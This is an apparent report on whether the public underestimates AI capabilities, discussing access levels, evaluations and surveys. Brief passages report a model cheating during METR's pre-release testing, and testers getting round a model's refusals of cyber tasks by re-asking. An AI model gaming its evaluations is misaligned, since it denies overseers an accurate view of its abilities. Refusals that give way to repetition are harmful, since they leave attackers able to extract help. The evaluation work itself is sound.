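# Public Underestimation of AI Capabilities and the Debate over Access to AI Models

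## Models, access and capability tests

Many people who work in AI think that most of the public, along with the officials who act for them, underestimate current AI systems. They argue that this mistake shapes the debate over access to the strongest models, including which models a company may offer to everyone, which it should keep for approved users, and which it may publish for download. They also argue that tests of the models' abilities could correct the mistake.

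The claim that the public underestimates AI needs checking at every step, because some of the best surveys find little underestimation of what AI can do now. This requires background on the models, the terms on which developers release them, and the tests of their capabilities.

### Frontier models and agents

The AI models discussed in this report are large language models. A company trains such a model on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, put the Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K3.1 Pro at three trillion parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and much of the argument about access is about who has the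 weights.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Models soon lose this status. GPT-5, which OpenAI released as its flagship in August 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes as an overall measure of what a model can do. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

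Most people encounter AI models as chatbots. They type a question, the model writes an answer within seconds or minutes, and they decide what to do with it. An agent is the same kind of model running in a loop. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, gives the model tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

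A chatbot can suggest the cause of a software fault, while an agent can open the code, reproduce the fault, write a repair, run the tests, and start again if the repair broke something else. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Agents can work for hours on larger jobs.

### Levels of access

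Developers make models available on very different terms. The table runs from the most closed level to the most open.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor or withdraw | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | The developer's staff and any testers it invites | All use; it can switch the model off | Little, unless someone steals the weights |
| Restricted | People and organisations the developer approves | Use on its servers; it can drop a user or close the programme | Whatever approved users have already made or learned with the model |
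| Paid | Anyone who pays, through an app or a programming interface | Use on its servers; it can ban accounts, add filters or retire the model | The same, across far more users |
| Free | Anyone who opens the app, within usage limits | The same as for paid use, though it may know less about who the users are | The same, across more users still |
| Open-weight | Anyone who downloads the weights and can run them, or uses a copy that someone else hosts | Only use of copies on its own servers | The release itself: copies spread, and their holders can remove the safeguards |

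Developers have stronger models than the ones they release. Outsiders learn about an unreleased model mainly from what its developer publishes, so they cannot confidently say how far ahead of released models it is.

Restrictions on access to a model can last for days or for much longer. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it within days. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to trusted defenders of software. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company's reason was that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and defenders needed a head start before attackers had anything similar. Governments restrict access too, as when US export controls took Claude Fable offline for nearly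 three weeks in June 2026.

In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, Tanabe (2026) suggested that withholding such models may split the supply of AI into two tiers, one open to everyone and one limited to certain users and uses. She thought the split was rational for developers in high-risk fields, but likely to open gaps in competitiveness between those with the restricted models and those without. She considered the outcome unsettled, because it depends on how strictly developers and governments control access and how soon comparable models become widely available.

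Paid and free models are both public, and the developer has much the same control over each. Paying usually changes which model a user gets and how much they can use it. OpenAI's launch list for Astra included its paid plans but not free accounts. Most ChatGPT users don't pay. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that in mid-2026 more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week and a little over 50 million paid for it. Only a small share of paying users ran coding agents.

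Open-weight release differs in kind from the other levels of access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes its benefits and risks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own task, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it. Researchers can study it in ways they can't study a closed model. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

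A closed model can become open from one week to the next. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Until then, the company could still have decided not to release them.

"Open-weight" is also a narrower term than "open source", although people use the two interchangeably. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires, so users can modify these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

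### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks whose results they can check, often letting it work as an agent with tools, and count its successes. Before counting, they try to bring out the model's full ability by adjusting its prompts and tools and sometimes by training it further, a process called elicitation. Poor elicitation makes the model look weaker than it is.

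The time horizon, a widely cited measure from the independent non-profit METR, estimates how long a task must take a human before an AI agent's chance of completing it falls to 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It tunes the agent on a small practice set, then runs it six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs.

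A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take a person, not how long the agent works. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The person in the comparison is a capable newcomer to the project, who needs longer than someone who already knows the code.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school testing to combine many tests into one scale. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and models the chance of success as

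P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. On the scale that CAISI (2026) published with its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds on the same task were about twelve times as high.

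Developers, government institutes and independent groups all run evaluations. Developers publish their results when they launch a model, and they benefit if those results look good. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, estimated the gap at about eight months.

AISI and CAISI post their findings on their websites and sometimes work together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered an earlier Moonshot model that was already in use but whose weights were not yet due for release. AISI's tests include a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

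Independent groups such as METR and Epoch AI publish on their own sites but often depend on developers for early access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. The estimate of Sol's time horizon was uncertain because it depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

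### What AI can do in December 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, so the test can barely distinguish between stronger models. OpenAI reported that, by the time it launched, Astra had also helped solve long-standing open problems.

AI agents can finish software jobs that would take a skilled person more than a working day. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable.

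METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that the latest models can complete tasks that would take a person about one working week.

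Open-weight models can also do serious work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model worked backwards from the fixes to create working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. AI can do a hard day's programming, but someone who says that it cannot yet do her whole job may well be right.

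### How far open-weight models trail

The newest estimate of the gap between open and closed models is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

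Other general estimates are a little higher. In an analysis published in May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026, and Mozilla calculated about 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the outlier, probably in part because CAISI uses non-public tests, which developers cannot prepare for.

The gap between open-weight and closed models looks wider in cybersecurity, where most of the worry about open release lies. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry measured GLM-5.3 in October and reported the result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, with Moonshot's model matching one that Anthropic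 had released in June.

Raschka's comparison leaves out private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier, so the gap to the best models in existence is probably longer than three months. The three-month gap matters more for the debate on access, though, because it is roughly how long keeping a model closed can keep its abilities scarce. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at building cyberattacks, and by late September Anthropic's researchers had found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, which anyone could download.

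## What counts as underestimating an AI system

A person underestimates an AI system when they believe it is worse at a task than tests show. The belief and the test must concern the same task, system and date. Nobody can check the claim "AI is bad at math" because it doesn't specify a system or a date, but anyone with the problems can check the claim "GPT-5 would solve fewer than half of these fifty problems today."

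Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the same trained model can support very different systems, depending on the instructions, tools and filters a company adds to it. Lin recommends that anyone describing a capability specify these as well as the model. Someone who has only chatted with a model and a tester who has run it as an agent with a code editor have used different systems, so they can disagree about its capabilities without either being wrong.

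### Measuring the error

Suppose researchers ask people how often a system would succeed at each of n tasks, and testers have measured how often it does. For task i, call the belief bᵢ and the measured success rate pᵢ. The signed error is

eᵢ = bᵢ − pᵢ

A negative value means underestimation and a positive one means overestimation. Across all the tasks,

mean signed error = (1/n) Σ (bᵢ − pᵢ)

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |bᵢ − pᵢ|

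The mean signed error shows whether beliefs are too low or too high on average, and the mean absolute error shows how far they are from the truth on average, in either direction. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Task | Belief | Measured success | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | −15 | 15 |
| B | 60% | 50% | +10 | 10 |
| C | 40% | 83% | −43 | 43 |
| D | 30% | 70% | −40 | 40 |
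| E | 20% | 10% | +10 | 10 |
| Mean | 46% | 61.6% | −15.6 | 23.6 |

This group underrates the system by 15.6 points on average but overrates it on tasks B and E. The result also depends on which tasks were chosen. Without C and D, the mean signed error would be +1.7, and the same people would seem to overrate AI slightly.

Averaging people's estimates can also hide errors. If half of a group thinks a system always succeeds at a task, the other half thinks it never does, and the measured success rate is 50%, the group's average estimate is exactly right even though every member is wrong by 50 percentage points. Researchers avoid this by calculating each person's absolute error before averaging.

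Measurements of an AI system's capabilities also contain errors. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so imprecise that guesses of 8 hours and 40 hours were both consistent with it. When testers fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, the measured result is too low, and people who underestimate the model seem more accurate than they are.

### Five views that are not underestimation

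People often hold views about AI that sound like a low opinion of its abilities but concern something else.

Someone can judge today's AI models correctly and still expect them to improve slowly, so a forecast of slow progress does not by itself show that a person underestimates them. Forecasts for 2030 also can't yet be checked against results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* summarises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asked experts and members of the public to predict AI milestones. On capability, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The gap is smaller than one of the Index's headline figures suggests. Its highlights give the experts' forecast of the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 as 80%, against the public's 10%, but the chapter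 itself gives the experts' median as 18%.

Doubting an AI system's reliability is also different from underestimating it. A nurse may know that a model calculates drug doses correctly 95% of the time and still refuse to rely on it, because one error in twenty is far too many. Experts have doubts about reliability as well. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reported 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 70% of AI experts and 66% of US adults were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

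Other people have little use for AI. A gardener may accept that it writes good software but not need any. People also report their own use of AI inaccurately. In the experiments behind *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants predicted that they would use AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but more than 21% did. The participants also overestimated how much AI helped them on simple tasks. If people misjudge how much AI helps them, their answers about its usefulness are weak evidence of what they think it can do, and even weaker evidence of its actual capabilities.

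Distrust of AI companies is a judgement about how they behave. Among the experts in the Pew survey, 60% of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Few people would attribute the academics' distrust to ignorance of what the models can do.

People can dislike AI's effects and still think highly of its abilities. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), 53% of US adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected AI to improve that ability. A tool that wrote badly would be less of a threat to creative thinking, because fewer people would let it write for them.

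### The gap between experts and the public in Pew's surveys

Pew's 2024 surveys also found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of US adults, thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Readers can easily take this much-quoted gap to mean that experts know what AI can do and the public doesn't.

However, the question asked whether the effects would be good, and someone who expects AI to be extremely capable and to put millions out of work would say they would be bad. There is some evidence in the surveys that many people think this way, as 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. This is hard to reconcile with the public thinking AI is feeble, although people might also expect employers to replace workers with something worse. For truck drivers, more experts (62%) than members of the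 public (33%) expected fewer jobs.

A less-quoted question in the same surveys comes much closer to asking about capability. Pew asked whether AI "today" would do certain tasks better than people who do them for a living. On driving, 51% of experts and 19% of the public said it would. On writing songs, the two groups nearly agreed, at 16% and 14%. The share of the public who said AI would do better ranged from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnoses.

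The driving gap is suggestive, and it is probably the best evidence for underestimation in these surveys. It still doesn't meet the definition:

- McClain and colleagues compared the beliefs of two groups with each other. They did not compare either with measured performance, and the experts could be the ones who were wrong.
- The question named no system. "AI" could mean a robotaxi or the driver assistance in a family car.
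- Doing better than professionals is a higher bar than doing the task.
- The public was more often unsure. On customer service, 16% of US adults and 4% of experts said they did not know who would do better, and a person who doesn't know has not underestimated anything.

The experts were 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who chose to reply, so they do not represent the whole field. All the answers date from 2024, before the release of any current frontier model. Some later surveys did compare beliefs with measured results, and several found little underestimation.

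### Hard cases

Even with a named task, system and date, it can be unclear what the measured answer is.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how the ability shows on a given occasion. A single success or failure does not settle whether a model has the ability. If a model succeeds at a task once in ten tries, "can the model do this?" has no good answer, and it is better to ask how often it succeeds. People who say "never" or "usually" are both wrong, because the rate is 10%.

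How much a 10% success rate matters is a further question, and it depends on whether someone can recognise a success when it comes. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 96% chance in thirty. The real chances are usually lower, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. Extra tries are useful to a hacker, who finds out at once whether an attack worked and can keep going until one does. They are much less useful to a patient who gets ten different diagnoses and can't tell which one is correct. A survey question about a task that can be retried should state how many tries it allows.

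A model may succeed at a task only when an expert writes the prompt. Capability means what a system can do when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable tools, so a person who asks casually, sees a failure and concludes that the model can't do the task has underestimated it. She may still be right about what it will do for her. Both success rates, with expert prompting and with casual prompting, matter to the debate over access, because the risk of misuse depends largely on what skilled people can get out of a model, while much of the benefit depends on what everyone else can.

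*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that researchers often give human participants instructions and practice trials but test models with neither. This is a reason to doubt the view, held by some people, that expert prompting is cheating. But if the prompt contains the key step of the solution, the expert has done part of the task, and the result measures the expert and the model together.

The hardest case to judge may be a system that can do each task in a job but not the whole job. This happens partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. Agents can often repair mistakes, which raises that figure. But a job also includes deciding which tasks need doing, and a test made up of separate, well-described tasks doesn't measure that.

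A worker who says that AI can't do her job is making a claim about the whole job, so a list of tasks that AI does well doesn't refute it. She would be underestimating AI if she also concluded that it can't do those tasks. Researchers who ask about jobs but score the answers against tests of single tasks will mistake accurate answers for underestimation.

### Judging one ability from another

Nobody can try a model on everything, so people watch it do a few things and guess at the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make these guesses the "human generalization function". They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions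 from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's expectations for the other. People were more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one. Failure on an easy question lowered their expectations for a hard one, while success hardly raised them.

Vafa and his co-authors then trained a small language model to predict people's revised beliefs, and compared the predictions with the real answers of eight models: Alpaca 7B, three sizes of Llama-2, Mistral Instruct, StripedHyena Nous, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each question the score was

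yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the person's belief that it would, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. A higher α represents a more cautious user. At α = 1 she uses the model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and at α = 99 only when she is at least 99% sure.

On a scale where a perfect score is 1, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models for the least cautious user, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, the weakest model. For the most cautious user, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. The differences for that user were small, and GPT-4 still led for users who wanted 90% certainty. GPT-4's good answers led people to expect success on questions that it then got wrong, so a better model could produce worse decisions for a cautious user. All eight models are now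 very old, and the participants were judging an unnamed model, so the scores do not carry over to current systems.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) proposed in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise about AI by assuming that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. On this account, people weigh ability against difficulty much as CAISI's scale does, except that they use a task's difficulty for humans.

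ChatGPT 3.5, the model tested, solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants wrongly expected it to do worse on the problems that people found hard, though their expectations fell with difficulty only about half as steeply as they did for a human. Their opinion of ChatGPT fell more when they saw it fail an easy problem than when they saw it fail a hard one.

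This habit produces errors in both directions. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose which problems to give an AI that solved 66% of them, whether they were easy or hard for people. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of the participants who worked with a chatty, named AI gave it every problem, compared with 15% of those who worked with the same AI presented as a plain "black box".

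They found the opposite error, in which a strange mistake can make people dismiss a good system, with a real parenting-advice chatbot that is mostly accurate. Parents saw equally useless answers, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. The bizarre answers reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the humanlike ones did, and fewer of the parents who saw them chose to use the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%).

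Later work suggests that people overestimate how closely an AI's abilities are linked. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already reported that people expect an AI's abilities to go together, even after seeing that they don't. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 240 people and a scripted assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People who ended one task rating the assistant 10 points higher began the next, unrelated task rating it 3 to 4 points higher.

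Biswas and his co-authors treat any carry-over between tasks as a mistake. That seems too strict, since skill at one task is usually some evidence of skill at another. Their other main result, which is more worrying, is that within a task people changed their minds in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified. The scripted assistant never got better or worse, whereas real models change every few months. If people learn about real models at the same rate, their beliefs could easily fall behind.

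Specialists have a similar problem. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that strong benchmark results can lead practitioners to expect the same gains on a much wider range of untested tasks.

### Trust in confident answers

Trusting a chatbot's answers too much is different from believing that it can do a lot. A person can accept a false answer about tax law without realizing that the same model could write her a working tax program.

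Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how much people trust individual answers from language models. They posted the paper in January 2024, and UC Irvine (2025) announced its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* a year later. The study's 301 participants read questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

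To score the estimates, the researchers sorted them into M groups by stated confidence and computed

calibration error = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is one group of answers, N is the total number, conf is the average confidence in the group and acc is the share of its answers that were right. Like the mean absolute error, this measure ignores direction, so they also looked at which way people missed. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly thought the models were more accurate than they were.

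People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they put more confidence in the right answer about 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and his co-authors chose questions for each model that ranged from low to high model confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, and PaLM2 got 50%. People who expect a model to do well will seem to overestimate it more on these questions than on everyday ones. Distrusting the model did not help participants much. When they replaced its answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions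 would have been right 39% of the time.

The researchers collected people's reactions to versions of an answer that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates came much closer to the truth.

That remedy works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and newer models' confidence still isn't. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average. They are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so their stated confidence is most misleading on the questions users are least able to check.

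## How accurately the public judges current models

In August 2026, Anthropic asked the American public and its own staff largely the same questions about AI. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now and very different answers about what it will be able to do by 2030. The results, published in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), are the most direct evidence against the claim that the public underestimates current models, although the comparison has weaknesses and the findings of other surveys are more mixed.

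### Anthropic's survey of the public and its staff

The polling firm Morning Consult ran the public survey online from 11 to 23 August. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the researchers kept answers from 10,980 US adults after removing repeat respondents. They weighted the answers to match the population on age, sex, race, education, region and income. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments between 9 and 12 August and did not weight their answers.

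In some of the questions, people said when AI would be technically able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. The tasks ranged from routine email to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Unlike Pew's question about AI's effect on the country, these questions were about capability.

Staff and the public largely agreed about the present, but 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, measured in working time, while staff expected it to be able to do 75% of theirs. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

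The public's expectations were still high by ordinary standards. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, and the median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, roughly double its usual rate. The median employee's answers implied 17.1%. These figures depend on the model as well as the answers, but even the lower one suggests that the public doesn't consider AI trivial.

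### What the agreement is worth

Agreement between the public and Anthropic's staff doesn't prove that the public is right, because both groups could be making the same mistake. The staff are well informed, since they build and use these models every day, but their answers are still opinions, and Sacher and colleagues did not check either group's answers against test results.

The staff also have an interest in AI being impressive, because they work for a company that sells it. This strengthens the case against public underestimation. If the staff overrate today's models, so do members of the public who give the same answers. Those answers could be too low only if the staff also underrate the models, which seems unlikely for employees of an AI company.

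A more serious problem is that experts and novices will agree about some tasks however much they differ in knowledge. Hardly anyone who has used a chatbot would deny that it can write a routine email, and presumably few people in either group thought in August that AI could already make Nobel-level discoveries. Only answers about tasks between these extremes can show whether the public is well informed.

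The two groups may also have had different systems in mind. The questions were about "AI" in general, and Anthropic's employees have more experience than most people with agents and, in some cases, with the company's unreleased models. If the employees were rating those systems while the public was rating a free chatbot, the public gave a weaker system about the same ratings as the employees gave a stronger one, which would suggest that the public overestimated the chatbot.

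Then there are the people who had no opinion. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public chose "don't know", and the researchers left them out of the percentages. Staff could skip a question but did not have a "don't know" option. To recover the share of everyone asked, one multiplies:

share of everyone = share of those with an opinion × (1 − share who didn't know)

For the Nobel-level discovery, this adjustment lowers the share of American adults who expected it to be possible by 2030 from 39% to between 31% (39% × 0.79) and 34% (39% × 0.88). The gap with the staff grows from 52 percentage points to between 57 and 60.

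The same correction, counting people with no opinion, applies to the answers about the present. If 70% of those with an opinion thought that AI could already do some task, that would be only 55–62% of everyone asked, and the public's answers would be less like the staff's. Leaving out people with no opinion is reasonable when judging whether those with an opinion underestimate AI, but misleading when estimating how many Americans realise that AI can do the task.

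The public sample came from an online panel that people had chosen to join, so it missed everyone who doesn't use the internet. Those people probably know less about AI than average, and the researchers acknowledge that weighting may not correct for such differences. Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September and got similar results. The biggest change was a rise from 39% to 44% in the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030. The similar results show that the answers are fairly stable, but they don't rule out a bias that both samples share.

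The groups rate current AI similarly, but one result suggests that their experience of it differs. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time they need for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. According to PyTorchKR, they concluded that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market. That is plausible, since a programmer with a coding agent may well save more time than an office worker with a chatbot. But nobody timed either group, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* found in experiments that people overestimate how much AI helps them with simple tasks.

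### AI compared with professionals

Other pollsters have asked whether AI does particular jobs better or worse than people. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how capable AI was "now" at 22 activities, "compared to people who do these things professionally". Each person rated a random 15 activities, so about 750 people rated each one, and sampling error is up to about four percentage points. YouGov also asked how AI would compare in a decade. The table shows eight of the 22 activities.

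| Activity | AI better now | About equal now | AI worse now | Not sure | AI better in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% | 14% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 20% | 24% | 23% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 17% | 39% | 19% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% | 18% | 31% |
| Writing news articles | 20% | 22% | 42% | 16% | 24% |
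| Providing customer service | 18% | 20% | 48% | 13% | 20% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 16% | 54% | 16% | 22% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 10% | 57% | 23% | 13% |

More people rated AI above the professionals than below them on only four of the 22 activities: translation, software, weather forecasting and content recommendations. But many people thought AI at least matched the professionals. On diagnosis, 43% said so and 38% rated it worse.

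People expected little to change over ten years. The share who thought AI would outperform professionals rose by no more than nine percentage points on any activity, and on translation it fell by two. These forecasts are consistent with Anthropic's survey, in which the public and the staff differed about how fast AI would improve.

Respondents to a much larger, earlier survey rated AI more highly. For a series called the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents judged how well "an AI tool or application could perform this task today" for 14 work tasks. For research, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans. The lowest figure was 44%, for service and support. The percentages here are shares of everyone asked, including people who answered "don't know".

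In YouGov's own survey, about four months later, 43% of people rated AI as at least equal to professionals at "conducting scientific research", 32 points lower than the earlier figure for research. Models had improved in the meantime, so the difference in wording is a more likely explanation than a real fall in the public's opinion. Research at work can mean looking up a supplier, while scientific research suggests a laboratory, and YouGov explicitly asked for a comparison with professionals. On customer service, which the two surveys described more similarly, the figures were 44% and 38%. Selected figures could therefore be used to argue either that Americans think highly of AI or that they don't.

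Anthropic also asked how much people wanted AI involved in their own work. Even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted no AI involvement. Reluctance to use AI for a task is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks AI is bad at it.

### Opinions have changed less than the models

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on surveys by Gallup and Bentley University. In 2026, Americans still thought AI did worse than people on every task that Gallup had also asked about in 2023. The share who said so had fallen by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that shift was to the view that AI does about as well as people. The share who thought AI was better rose only for helping students with homework or studying, from 26% to 29%.

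In Pew's 2024 survey, 26% of the public thought that AI would do better than professionals at medical diagnosis, compared with 22% in YouGov's spring 2026 survey. The samples and wording differ, so this isn't evidence of a fall, but there is no sign of a large rise either.

AI models have improved enormously since 2023. If AI's ability at a task rises a lot and people's opinion of it rises only a little, they become more likely to underestimate it, but they may not be underestimating it yet. People who greatly overrated the chatbots of 2023 could hold the same opinion today and be about right. Comparing AI with people is also a crude measure, because a system can improve for years at driving or giving financial advice and still be worse than a professional. But if AI has recently overtaken professionals at a task, an opinion that has hardly changed since 2023 is probably now too low.

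### Beliefs and results in medical diagnosis

Medical diagnosis may be such a task. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which the company described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials.

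If that result were conclusive, only the 22% of YouGov's respondents who thought AI was better at diagnosis than professionals would have been right. The 59% who rated it as equal or worse would have underestimated it. Another 18% were unsure.

But the belief and the measurement don't match as closely as they should:

- YouGov asked about "AI", and Microsoft tested one specialised system. Someone who pictured a chatbot answering a question about a sore knee was judging something else.
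- YouGov finished its survey more than six months before Microsoft published its results.
- Nobody has to examine a simulated patient or notice that she looks ill. A respondent who thinks of diagnosis as everything that happens in a doctor's office could reasonably rate AI lower.
- The physicians were generalists, and the hardest cases were of a kind that a generalist would often pass to a specialist. Their 36% is a poor guide to how the whole profession would do.

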